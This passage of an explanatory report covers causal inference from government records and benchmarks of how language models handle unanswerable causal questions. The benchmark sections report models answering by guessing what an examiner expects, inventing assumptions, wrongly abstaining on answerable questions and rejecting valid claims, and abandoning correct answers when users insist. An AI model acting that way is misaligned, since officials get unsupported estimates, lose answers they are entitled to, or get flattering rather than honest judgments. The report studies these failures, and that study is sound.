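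A second trace can supply that. Suppose some claimants had subscribed to a newsletter about courses. Among participants, 65% of subscribers and 45% of non-subscribers sent more than ten applications, and 66% of subscribers and 50% of non-subscribers found work. Both groups took the course, so it can't explain the difference between them. If motivation explains it, a 20-point gap in applications corresponds to a 16-point gap in employment. The 25-point gap in applications between participants and non-participants then corresponds to a 20-point gap in employment that would have existed without the course, which leaves an effect of zero.

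The newsletter must be related to finding work only through motivation and joining, so the method fails if the newsletter also listed vacancies. The applications must be related to joining and to the newsletter only through motivation, so the method also fails if advisers offered places to people who had applied for many jobs. Both proxies must vary enough with motivation to be informative. The arithmetic here also assumes that motivation adds the same number of points whether or not someone joins. More general versions of the method do not need this assumption. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues accept that nobody can test the conditions on the proxies from the data, but argue that these conditions may be easier to judge than the usual claim that the files contain every confounder. That seems right when an official can say what the newsletter contained.

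### Calculating a range

Without proxies, a certificate or a lottery, the original table still rules out some answers. If all 2,000 claimants had taken the course, the 600 participants who found work would still have found it, and anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 non-participants might have too. The employment rate would then be between 600 and 1,600 out of 2,000, or 30% to 80%. If nobody had taken the course, the 400 non-participants who found work would still have found it, and anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 participants might have too, which gives a rate of 20% to 70%. The effect of the course is therefore between 30 − 70 = −40 and 80 − 20 = +60 percentage points.

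With no data, the range would run from −100 to +100, so the table has halved it. More rows will not narrow it further. For a yes-or-no outcome, a range calculated this way always includes zero, so it can never show on its own that a programme helps or harms.

If the office confirms that claimants chose whether to join, it is reasonable to assume that participants would have been at least as likely as non-participants to find work, whether both groups took the course or neither did. Without the programme, at least 40% of participants would then have found work, so the rate for everyone would be at least 40%. With it, at most 60% of non-participants would have found work, so the rate for everyone would be at most 60%. The effect is now between −40 and +20 points, so an official who would need a gain of 25 points to justify the cost can conclude that the programme falls short.

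| Assumption | Employment if all take part | Employment if none do | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30–80% | 20–70% | −40 to +60 |
| Participants are at least as employable | 30–60% | 40–70% | −40 to +20 |
| The programme costs nobody a job | 50–80% | 20–50% | 0 to +60 |
| Both of the above | 50–60% | 40–50% | 0 to +20 |
| Participants are at most as employable | 60–80% | 20–40% | +20 to +60 |

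The assumption that the programme keeps nobody out of work is harder to defend, since a course takes time that people could spend on applications. Okumura and Usui, two economists who combine such assumptions to study the returns to schooling, warn that either assumption alone often leaves a range too wide to be useful. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range, as the table does. An official who rejects an assumption can then see how much wider the range becomes without it. The range for racial bias in police use of force came from similar reasoning. Some neural networks now output bounds directly.

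### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis begins with an estimate and works out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn it. For a yes-or-no factor such as motivation,

head start = difference in how common the factor is × its effect on finding work

If the programme did nothing, the head start must account for all 20 points. A factor that raises the chance of work by 40 points would have to be 50 points more common among participants, as it is in world B. A factor that raises it by 25 points would have to be 80 points more common, and one that raises it by less than 20 points could not explain the whole gap.

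The analyst can use the recorded columns to judge whether such a factor is plausible. Suppose that having worked in the previous year raises the chance of finding work by 15 points and is 20 points more common among participants. It accounts for 3 points of the gap, so a hidden factor would have to matter nearly seven times as much. This is reassuring only if the office has recorded the most important influences, which a job office with no data on motivation probably hasn't done.

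Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used a version of this argument in 1959 against the suggestion that some hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Participants in the job programme were 1.5 times as likely to find work, so by the same rule the hidden trait need only be 1.5 times as common among them, and it is much easier to think of a trait like that.

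### Checks that can expose a bad design

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero. The job programme can't have affected whether people had a job the year before it began. If 55% of participants had worked that year and 35% of the others had, the groups were already different, and the analyst should not treat the later gap as the programme's effect. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues give the example of air pollution measured after a hospital admission, which cannot have caused the admission. If the two are still related after adjustment, something else is probably affecting both.

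A causal graph can also imply that certain columns are unrelated, which the analyst can test. If the office really drew lots, winners and losers should differ in age, sex and work history only by chance. If nearly all the winners are under 30, somebody didn't follow the procedure. The graph of world B can't be tested this way, because it has an arrow between every pair of its three variables and so fits any table.

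A design can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose some claimants recovered from a long illness just before the programme and joined because they felt ready to work. Their earlier employment could match everyone else's, even though they would have found jobs without the course. Two biases can also cancel out in the earlier year but not in the later one, or there may be too few files to show a difference. Failing a check is stronger evidence than passing one, provided the intervention could not have affected the control outcome.

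### Who supplies the graph

Every method so far needs a graph or some other assumption about how the data arose. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) explain in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* that without assumptions, causal stories can "disagree wildly" about an effect while fitting the observed data equally well. Worlds A and B both produce the job office's table, so a model given only that table can't determine whether the effect is identifiable.

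Analysts can try to infer the graph from the data with algorithms that look for columns that become unrelated after adjusting for others. These algorithms rely on their own assumptions and usually find several graphs that fit the data, as Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Jarvisalo (2015) note. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) gives an algorithm for that situation. It returns a formula only if the same formula is correct for every graph that fits, and otherwise reports failure. It would report failure for a table with two related columns, because one of the graphs that fit has a hidden common cause.

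Researchers who test AI systems have to decide whether the data can support a causal answer before they can mark the AI's response. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, give each table a story and use the graph behind the story to decide whether abstention is correct. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly according to how permeable their soil is. Permeability also affects erosion, but nobody measures it, so the right response is to abstain from estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. If the farmers had chosen at random whether to irrigate, the same columns would support an estimate.

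The best sources for a causal graph are the staff who allocated places, filled in the fields and deleted the files, and the rules they worked under. A language model can draft the graph from documents and general knowledge, but the staff should check it, especially for missing arrows, because leaving an arrow out rules out an effect, while including one only allows for it. A model can also make the opposite mistake and add a hidden common cause to every graph. It will then flag almost every question, including those the records can answer because a lottery decided who got a place. The model should have to name the hidden cause and explain how it could have influenced both the intervention and the outcome in that office.

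When experts disagree, the analyst should run the procedure on each of their graphs. If the answers agree, the dispute doesn't matter for this question. If they differ, averaging them would produce a number that follows from nobody's account. Suppose one member of staff remembers that keen claimants volunteered, which gives a range of −40 to +20 points. Another remembers that advisers sent people who were struggling, which gives +20 to +60. A range that allows for either account runs from −40 to +60, exactly where the analyst started. It would be better to find the fact on which the two accounts differ and ask for evidence of it:

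"I can't give you a single figure, because your staff disagree about how claimants got their places. If the office drew lots, the programme raised employment by about 20 points. If keener claimants volunteered, it raised employment by at most 20 points and may have lowered it. If advisers chose people who were struggling, it raised employment by at least 20 points. The referral forms, or the instructions advisers received at the time, should show which happened."

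## How well language models recognise unanswerable causal questions

A language model can know every rule for reading a causal graph and still give an official a number the records can't support. Leban and colleagues test for this directly in CausalDS, the exam with the irrigation story. Its latest version (2026) covers twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Other tests used older models but measured things CausalDS doesn't, such as whether a model names the missing information and whether it keeps its answer when the user disagrees.

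### How CausalDS builds its questions

The questions come from a generator that works in four steps:

1. A program draws a causal graph. It starts from a small pattern, such as a chain or a common cause, and sometimes attaches others. Some of the variables may be hidden.
2. A language model names the variables and writes a story that describes every arrow. An automatic check compares the names and the story with the graph, and sends back any that add or omit a cause.
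3. The program adds equations to the graph, which makes it a structural causal model, and uses them to generate a table. It can replace some columns with several noisy measurements and give the true values for only a small share of the rows.
4. Standard software works out from the graph whether the effect is identifiable. If it is, the program computes the true effect from the equations. If it isn't, the right answer is to abstain.

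The models receive the story and the table, but not the graph or the equations. They can't have memorised the answers, because the stories and data are new. Leban and colleagues generated 953 of these scenes and drew two tests from them. The realistic test has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published studies. The hard test has 200 tasks, with noisier tables and more difficult graphs. Each model took both tests three times, in a sandbox where it could read the files and run Python but not use the internet.

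Some tasks only required the model to reconstruct the graph from the story. On the realistic exam, the models did this perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Their mistakes therefore came later, when they had to determine what conclusions the graph supported.

### Answers to half of the unanswerable questions

The effect was not identifiable in 16 of the realistic tasks and 56 of the hard ones. In the table below, "answerable" is the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly, counting only those that call for a sign, a yes or no, or something similar. "Abstention" is the share of correct decisions among the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones on which the model wrongly abstained.

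| Model | Answerable, realistic exam | Abstention, realistic exam | Answerable, hard exam | Abstention, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 78% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 52% | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 85% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% | 79% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 73% | 64% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 59% | 88% | 48% |
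| Kimi K3 | 96% | 34% | 86% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 29% | 70% | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.8 got every answerable question of this kind right on the realistic exam, but it also answered 40% of the unanswerable ones. Most of the other models show the same gap. The exception is GPT-6 Astra, which abstained correctly in every attempt at every unanswerable question except one, so the task is within reach of current models.

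A model's overall rank is a poor guide to how well it recognises unanswerable questions. Leban and colleagues combine whether answers are right and how large the numerical errors are into one score, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra came first on the realistic exam with 0.21 and Gemma 4 26B last with 0.66. GLM 5.3 came first on the hard exam with 0.56, although a third of its decisions on whether to abstain were wrong. GPT-6 Astra came fourth on that exam because of poor confidence intervals, and Gemma was last again with 1.59.

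The weaker models were also inconsistent. Five of the unanswerable questions on the realistic exam were about whether and how one could identify an effect. Qwen 3.6 35B recognised each of the five as unanswerable in at least one of its three attempts, but only one of them in all three. An official who asked such a model the same question twice could get a flag the first time and a number the second.

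### Instruments that identify less than models claim

The twelve models answered unanswerable questions in 796 of 2,592 attempts, or 31%. In 502 of those cases, the story contained an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing who gets the intervention. Another 243 involved larger graphs with a similar variable.

The job office's random invitation letters were an instrument that identified a 20-point effect on the chance of work, but only for the 20 people in every 100 who joined the programme because of a letter. The other 80 would have made the same choice without one, so the letters can't be used to estimate the programme's effect on them. If the programme had no effect on those 80, the average effect on all 100 would be 4 points. If it lowered their chance of work by 10 points, the average would be 4 − 8 = −4 points. The data therefore don't support a model's answer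 that sending everyone on the programme would have an effect of 20 points.

In the irrigation story, the instrument is a subsidy instead of letters. The records of the models' reasoning show that they reached the same wrong answer in different ways. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy might not identify the average effect on all farmland, but answered wrongly anyway because it guessed that "the question likely comes from a course or dataset" and that a simpler answer was expected. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the same difficulty and got round it by assuming a linear relationship, which the story does not mention. Gemma simply asserted that the instrument was enough. So a model may answer wrongly because it hasn't learned the rule, invents an assumption, or gives the answer it guesses an examiner expects. More instruction about instruments would probably help only with the first of these.

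The models did much better when there was a hidden common cause but no instrument. In 13 tasks on the hard exam, the table contained two traces of such a cause, like the newsletter and the job applications in the last section. CausalDS counts these tasks as unanswerable because the graph does not supply the extra assumptions the proxy method needs. Ten of the twelve models abstained correctly on more than 92% of them.

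The mistakes about instruments may be easy to reduce. The sandbox had the usual packages for statistics and machine learning but no causal-inference library, so the models had to work out identifiability for themselves. Since they could reconstruct the graph almost perfectly, they should make far fewer of these mistakes if they passed it to a program that runs Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm. Getting the graph right would be much harder in an agency, though.

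CausalDS is stricter than an official would want. A model gets no credit for giving bounds, or for reporting the 20-point effect among people who joined because of the letter when the question was about everyone. Either answer could be useful if the model labelled it correctly.

### Abstaining when the records could answer

There were 261 wrongful abstentions across the two exams, about a third of the number of unsupported answers. Many came from questions with a front-door solution, like the one in which the course helped people only through a certificate. The model identified a hidden common cause and abstained without checking whether the files recorded how the programme worked. GPT-5.5 was especially prone to wrongful abstentions, which made up 17% of the cases in its abstention figure on the hard exam, compared with less than 1% for GPT-6 Astra.

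Details that should make no difference can affect whether a model abstains. Leban and colleagues put one front-door problem into four stories, with the same data each time. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B both abstained on the same two stories and tried to estimate the effect in the other two. In a separate comparison, Kimi estimated two effects when the measurements were clean or moderately noisy, but abstained when they were very noisy. Its stated reason was that a hidden cause made the effect unidentifiable, yet the graph had not changed and Kimi had already been writing code to estimate the effect. An official who acted on that flag would look for a confounder when they needed better measurements. These experiments were small, but they suggest that a model can give the wrong reason for a flag even when it has run into a real difficulty.

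*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal with short written cases instead of tables. Each of its 5,147 cases has a scenario and usually a causal claim about it. Some scenarios contain a trap, such as confounding or selection bias, and others describe a sound design, such as a lottery or a randomised trial. About 40 annotators, mostly from advanced degree programmes, worked with language models to write and check the cases.

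In one test, models judged 50 valid claims and 50 invalid ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both rejected all the invalid claims, and accepted 60% and 90% of the valid ones, respectively. An agency that tested models only on invalid claims could therefore choose one that rejects everything. The sample is small, and all of these models are older than the leaders on CausalDS. But age alone doesn't explain the over-refusal, because GPT-4 Turbo, which is older still, judged all 100 claims correctly.

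### Naming a flaw and endorsing the claim

CausalDS accepts a blank answer as an abstention, so it can't show whether a model would tell an official what to look for. Geng and colleagues set three conditions for a good refusal:

1. The model identifies the threat, such as confounding or reverse causation.
2. It states the missing information that would settle the matter.
3. It declines to endorse the claim until someone supplies that information.

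In one test case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better than others, but they tend to have more experience and better training. A good refusal identifies this confounding and includes a question about whether anyone has compared similarly skilled players who received their balls at random. A reply that "more research is needed" earns no credit. An official needs a flag to meet very similar conditions.

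On 1,000 cases with traps, five models usually met the first condition and often failed the last:

| Model | Named the flaw | Named it but did not correct the verdict | Named it and reached a suitable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 51% | 26% |

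For example, a reply about the job programme might mention that keener claimants may have volunteered, but still conclude that the programme raised employment by 20 points. The official will probably remember that estimate better than the caveat.

The figure of about one half depends heavily on the choice of cases. On another set of 1,360 cases, Geng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted an invalid claim only 1.5% of the time, and the worst model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 17.3%. Both sets target particular weaknesses, so neither gives a rate that an agency should expect in practice. But the first set shows that a model can describe a flaw correctly and then ignore it, so grading flags by searching for words like "confounding" will pass many bad answers.

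### Giving way to the user

An official who has already announced a success may not welcome a flag that the data cannot support the claim. Geng and colleagues tested how models respond to disagreement by giving them 304 cases, then asserting a belief that conflicted with the model's answer.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
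| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly always right at first, but abandoned three-quarters of its correct answers when challenged. GPT-3.5 had the lowest accuracy before being challenged and the highest afterwards, because it corrected all of its wrong answers and kept most of the right ones. A model's initial accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond when challenged.

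A model should withdraw its flag when an official supplies a relevant new fact, but not when the official merely insists. If the official replies that the office assigned places by lottery, the model should give the estimate. It should keep the flag if the official replies only that the minister has already called the programme a success, because that is not evidence of how claimants got their places. A proper test would include both kinds of reply and check that the model changes its answer only in response to the facts. CausalDS includes neither, so GPT-6 Astra's excellent results there don't show how it would respond to an official who disagrees.

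### Misleading names and chance differences

Models can also go wrong by relying too little on the data. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, invented a drink and generated two datasets, one in which it improved health and one in which it did harm. They gave each dataset to three models twice, once calling the drink "HealthPlus" and once "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial all four times. Each model was right in two cases out of four, the score expected from guessing.

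Government programmes often have hopeful names, and a model that is swayed by how a programme sounds may report that a course called "Pathways to Success" works. It might also flag the wrong cases, raising doubts about a programme that sounds wasteful but not about one that sounds sensible. An agency could check for this by replacing the name with a neutral code and asking again.

Du and colleagues also gave models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed a bias in favour of men. Every model answered incorrectly. Some attributed the difference in success rates to gender, and others to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total disappears or reverses within subgroups. According to Du and colleagues, neither explanation holds. Women were not applying disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, and no discipline showed statistical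 evidence of bias after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The correct answer was that the figures did not establish bias, though they did not rule it out either.

The CausalPitfalls benchmark tests ten models on 15 challenges. Each challenge has five datasets and five versions of one core question, for 75 questions in all. In the challenge on Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, so a good score shows only that the model can follow instructions. The hardest version just asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Officials' questions usually resemble the hardest version, since someone who already knew the confounder would need less help.

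Du and colleagues also compared models' answers from the raw data alone with their answers after writing and running code. Using code greatly improved the answers on every type of problem and narrowed the gaps between models. GPT-4o marked all the answers against a rubric, and three statisticians marked 150 of them as a check.

Code helps a model read the table correctly, but it can't reveal how the office gave out places if the files don't record it. It may also make an unsupported answer look more careful. On the hard exam in CausalDS, models used a median of 116,000 tokens (the chunks of text they read and write) when they answered an unanswerable question, compared with 26,000 when they correctly abstained. A long analysis is therefore not evidence that the question had an answer.

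### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Even when a question is answerable, a model can mislead by claiming too much precision. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. Leban and colleagues checked 2,231 such intervals and found that only 39% contained the true effect. The figure was 79% when the columns had no added noise and 29% when the noise was worst. GPT-6 Astra was skilled at abstaining, but its intervals contained the true effect only 46% of the time.

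In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval around it was too narrow. The typical interval in these cases would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value. If that applied to the job programme in world A, where the estimate was 20 points with an interval from 16 to 24, the interval would need to run from about 9 to 31. An official who needed a gain of at least 15 points to justify the cost would approve the programme based on the narrower interval but hesitate if shown the wider one.

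Overstating precision is a different failure from answering an unanswerable question, and it needs a different test. A wider interval would not have corrected the analyst's error in world B, because the 20 points there measured the participants' head start. A model could learn to flag every case of hidden confounding and still overstate its precision on all other questions.

### The right strategy with the wrong details

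Unlike CausalDS, which uses invented data, *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses real data. It has 174 questions about 139 datasets from 73 research papers and three textbooks. For each question, the model has to name a strategy, fill in its details and then estimate the effect. For example, it might name difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that received the intervention with the change in a group that did not. It must then say which columns hold the groups and the dates, and which other columns to adjust for.

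A leading language model chose the right broad strategy for 81% of the questions but got the full specification right for only 38%. So when it chose the right strategy, it still got some detail wrong more than half the time. Some of these mistakes would ruin the estimate, such as adjusting for something the intervention affects (occupation, in the college degree example). An official who reads only that the model "adjusted for relevant differences" will not notice this kind of mistake.

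A specification is marked correct only if it matches the reference on every required field, including the label for the kind of effect, so some of the rejected answers may be harmless. But the gap between 81% and 38% is large enough that agencies should probably ask a model for its full specification and have someone check it.

CauSciBench (Acharya et al., 2025) covers similar ground using research papers, textbook problems and synthetic data. According to Leban and colleagues, the model picks a method, runs it in Python, and is scored on its choice of method and how close its estimate is to the reference. It must also report a standard error, but this is not scored, so a model could do well while being badly overconfident.

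Neither of these benchmarks can show whether a model abstains when it should, because every question in them has a reference answer. Researchers generally publish the questions they managed to answer and drop the others, so a benchmark built from their papers has a selection bias. When Leban and colleagues surveyed such sources to set the mix of questions for their realistic exam, they found that 99.6% of the problems were identifiable, so they had to add unanswerable ones.

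### From exam stories to government files

Nobody filters officials' questions in this way, so the share that the records can't answer is probably much higher than in any of these exams. A model might give an estimate for every answerable question and for half of the unanswerable ones. If 16 questions in 100 are unanswerable, as on the realistic exam, 8 of its 92 estimates have no support. If 60 in 100 are unanswerable, 30 of its 70 estimates have no support. So even if a model has a modest error rate on the exam, a large share of the estimates it gives officials could be unsupported.

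The exams are also easier than real files because they describe the threats to a causal answer. The irrigation story states that nobody measured the permeability of the soil, and the golf case mentions the players' experience, so a model only has to work out what follows. The job office's table has no column for motivation and no note that one is missing, so a model would have to think of that problem itself. The results from CausalDS therefore probably overstate how well the same models would do with an undocumented table.

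The scores may understate how well models recognise unanswerable causal questions in another respect, because CausalDS requires one correct answer at the first attempt, while a model used in an office can ask staff how they allocated places. None of the scores discussed here measures how well a model uses the staff's reply.

The errors in government records are also harder to deal with than those in the benchmarks. CausalDS adds noise to columns, but each noisy column depends on only one variable, so the noise never creates a false common cause. Robodebt's errors, by contrast, fell mainly on people with irregular earnings. CausalDS also provides the true values for some rows, much as an agency might if it collected payslips from a sample of claimants. A model could score perfectly on CausalDS without having to detect that a field's meaning changed halfway through the year, that "fraud" includes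 honest mistakes, or that officers create the records later used to judge them. CausalT5k includes selection traps, but it describes them in prose, so the model doesn't have to find them in a file.

A closer test would combine the tables of CausalDS with the three conditions from CausalT5k. Suppose a model receives the job office's table three times, once with a manual that describes a lottery, once with one that says claimants volunteered, and once with no manual. With the first, it should estimate an effect of about 20 points. With the second, it should flag the confounding, ask for a record of claimants' earlier job prospects, and perhaps offer a range. With no manual, it should ask how claimants got their places. A harder version would hide a footnote in the first manual saying that the office counts its own subsidised placements as work. The model would then have to notice that the lottery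 removed the confounding but did not correct how the outcome was measured.

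## Building training cases with known answers

Trainers can rarely use an agency's old files to teach a model which cases to flag, because nobody knows the true effect and so nobody can mark the model's answer. A randomised trial would supply the comparison needed to estimate the effect, but trials are hard to arrange. *Can Quasi-Experimental Evaluations That Rely on State Longitudinal Data Systems* (2021) explains that everyone involved, including staff and participants, must agree to give up control over who takes part. Trainers can instead simulate an agency and set the effect themselves, or look for the few programmes that have both administrative records and a trial.

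### Simulating an agency

*TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) describes the basic method. The designer first picks a cause, then generates the data it would produce and keeps the cause as the answer key. The problem can be as hard as the designer likes, and a program can still check answers quickly.

To teach a model when to flag a question, the designer also needs to know whether the records and documents determine the answer. The CausalDS generator already labels its questions this way, and the designer could adapt it to administrative data. The causal graph would also have to cover how staff chose people for the programme, which files survived and how clerks filled in each field. After generating records for the whole population, the simulator would delete the columns and files that the agency would not have. If files are missing, the identification algorithm must allow for selection, as Chen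 and Mooij's does. A language model would write manuals, forms and emails describing how the agency worked, instead of a story.

The identification algorithm can help explain a training case as well as label it. When Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm fails, it returns a pair of graphs. Väänänen and colleagues show how to use these graphs to construct the hedge, the graph structure that blocks identification. The designer can use the hedge to work out which missing information a good flag should name.

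A causal model should fix the causal structure and a language model should only write the text, as *CasualSynth* (2026) argues. A system that did both jobs would have to learn the structure from data, which is often not enough to determine it.

### One table with two manuals

Suppose a simulated child-protection department receives reports about 25,000 families in a year and investigates 10,000 of them. Some of the investigated families get a place on a home-visiting programme, and an official asks whether the visits reduce repeat reports.

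In this simulation the visits have no effect. Investigators offer places mainly to families in which a parent seems willing to accept help, but they don't record that impression. Half of the investigated families are willing, and their chance of a repeat report is 20 percentage points lower than the others', with or without visits. The simulator deletes the records of the 15,000 families that the department did not investigate. It also changes the definition of "repeat report" from July, when the programme expands. For families investigated before then, the field covers only calls from the public, but for later families it also covers reports from schools and the police.

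| Investigated | Families visited | With a repeat report | Families not visited | With a repeat report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 4,000 | 1,200 (30%) |
| July–December | 4,000 | 1,600 (40%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |
| Whole year | 5,000 | 1,800 (36%) | 5,000 | 1,700 (34%) |

Over the whole year, the visited families look slightly worse, but only because most of them joined after July, when the field was redefined to count more reports. Within each half of the year, they do 10 points better. A model that corrects only for the redefinition will wrongly credit the visits with that 10-point reduction. In the first half, 90% of visited families were willing, compared with 40% of the rest, and in the second half, 60% were, compared with 10%. Willingness has a 20-point effect, so the 50-point difference in willingness accounts for the whole 10-point gap.

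The manual for this version explains the July change and tells investigators to offer places to families "likely to engage". The model should reply along these lines:

"I can't tell from these files whether home visits reduce repeat reports. Within each half of the year, repeat reports were 10 points less common among visited families, but your investigators chose families they expected to cooperate, and those families might have done better anyway. I would need the investigators' impressions from the first visit, or data from a period when you assigned places by another rule."

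The simulator's true effect is zero, but "the visits have no effect" would also be a wrong answer, because the model could only have guessed it. The designer can show this by generating the same table from other simulated worlds, including one in which the visits help. The label must therefore come from the identification algorithm, not the true effect. The model should get credit for a conditional answer, which *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes in its definition of a "wise refusal".

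A second case keeps every row of the table but changes one paragraph of the manual. In the new version, the department drew lots in each half of the year to decide which of the families it had investigated would receive visits. The model should now estimate that the visits reduced repeat reports among investigated families by about 10 points, plus or minus 2, and abstaining would be over-refusal. The model must still compare families within each half of the year, or it will wrongly report that the visits slightly increased repeat reports. It also must not extend the result to the 15,000 families the department never investigated.

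A model that always abstains or always answers gets one of these twins wrong. The rows, column names and question are identical, so a model can only do well on both by using the manual. *FADO* (2026), a paper on networks that estimate effects from tables, illustrates the problem of having no manual with two causal models that produce the same correlation of 0.6 between *X* and *Y*. In one, *X* affects *Y*, and the effect is 1.2. In the other, *Y* affects *X*, so the effect of *X* on *Y* is zero. Given unlimited data, the network's estimate settles on the average of the two effects, weighted by how common each causal model was in training. With an even mix, the estimate would be 0.6, which is wrong for both. A similar network trained on the home-visiting twins without their manuals would learn to report a reduction of 5 points.

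### How new the pairing is

Pairing one table with two manuals makes sense because identifiability depends on assumptions, but it is not an established training method. The closest published designs each include part of it.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but umbrella sales don't cause the traffic jams. One question from each pair goes into training and the other into the test, so a model that has only learned to associate these words with "yes" will get the test question wrong. Models trained only on the answers did poorly, and training on the reasoning steps helped. The questions have yes-or-no answers and include no tables, and abstaining is never the correct answer.

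*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to abstain, using pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems. The model also learns to explain what is wrong with a problem it declines to solve. This is close to flagging data that cannot support a causal answer, but a mathematics problem contains all its conditions, whereas an agency's table can look complete even when the crucial fact is not in it.

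Wang and colleagues balanced the answers across question templates to keep a model from learning that a particular phrasing meant "yes". Designers of twin manuals should take the same precaution. If every answerable case had a manual containing the word "lottery", a model could learn to look for that word. Some manuals should therefore describe a lottery that decided something else, such as which files to audit, or one that staff overrode. Others should describe random assignment without using the word, for instance assignment by the last digit of a case number.

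### What models have learned from simulated cases

Most published training on simulated causal questions teaches models to answer and never to abstain, but it is still useful evidence about whether such training works. Trainers use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries each problem, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

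Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, compared the two methods on a dataset called RLCausal. Each question gives a complete graph of ten yes-or-no variables with every probability, so the task is to derive and calculate the answer. Some questions ask what observing one variable implies about another, some ask what would happen after an intervention, and some ask what would have happened in a case whose outcome is partly known. They trained models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 8,000 questions of a single type, then tested them on all three types.

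When the test questions matched the training questions in type, reinforcement learning beat imitation on observation and intervention questions for the two larger models. It did worse on counterfactual questions at every model size, and on all three types for the smallest model. When the test questions differed in type from the training questions, reinforcement learning was better for the two larger models. Before training, the smallest model attempted the calculations but seldom completed them correctly. After training, it guessed without calculating. The larger models learned to do the sums in smaller steps and made fewer errors such as treating an intervention as an observation, the error an analyst makes in world B.

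Part of this advantage comes from letting the model reason, because the imitation-trained models in the main comparison had to answer without reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without extra training beat its imitation-trained counterpart on observation and intervention questions. Lu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs some initial competence. If that is also true of flags, reinforcement learning would do little for a model that never flags. Most current models already abstain on some of the questions they should, so training would have some correct behavior to reinforce.

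Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) report larger gains in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* They generated questions from simulated causal models and used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on an existing causal benchmark rose from 27% to 70% with imitation and to 93.5% with reinforcement learning on 3,500 questions. OpenAI's much more expensive o3 scored 55%. But the example they print asks the model to imagine a world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships". That assumption makes the question answerable, but a model must not make it about a job office, and practice on thousands of such questions could teach the model to make it routinely. The researchers also built a test in which they removed two necessary conditions from each question, but the prompt told the model what to output if a condition was missing, which an official will not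 do.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) generates harder cases by having a language model write a simulator, which is a causal model in the form of a computer program. The language model adds one variable at a time and checks that the program still runs. This produced valid large simulators more reliably than writing the whole program at once. Training that progressed from simulators with two variables to ones with four, six and eight worked better than training on the same number of questions from only the easiest or only the hardest simulators. A model gained about as much from training on simulators it had written itself as from training on GPT-5's.

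Here too, the model is given the full causal system and always has to answer. When several counterfactual outcomes fit the observation, the checker accepts any of them. That is reasonable for a test of calculation, but a trainer who wants to teach flagging should reward the model for reporting that more than one outcome fits.

TRACE comes closest to an analyst's work. In each case, an advertising campaign's results have changed, and the model has to investigate a database using Python and the query language SQL. The simulator has introduced one of 11 hidden causes, such as a budget cap or a product going out of stock, or no cause. For some causes, the model must also identify the affected group, such as mobile users in the United States. Sun and colleagues first trained a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,200 successful investigations by Claude Opus 4.8, then applied reinforcement learning.

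| Model | Fully correct diagnoses, all cases | Correct when there was no cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.159 | 0.41 |
| After imitation | 0.637 | 0.76 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.757 | 0.49 |
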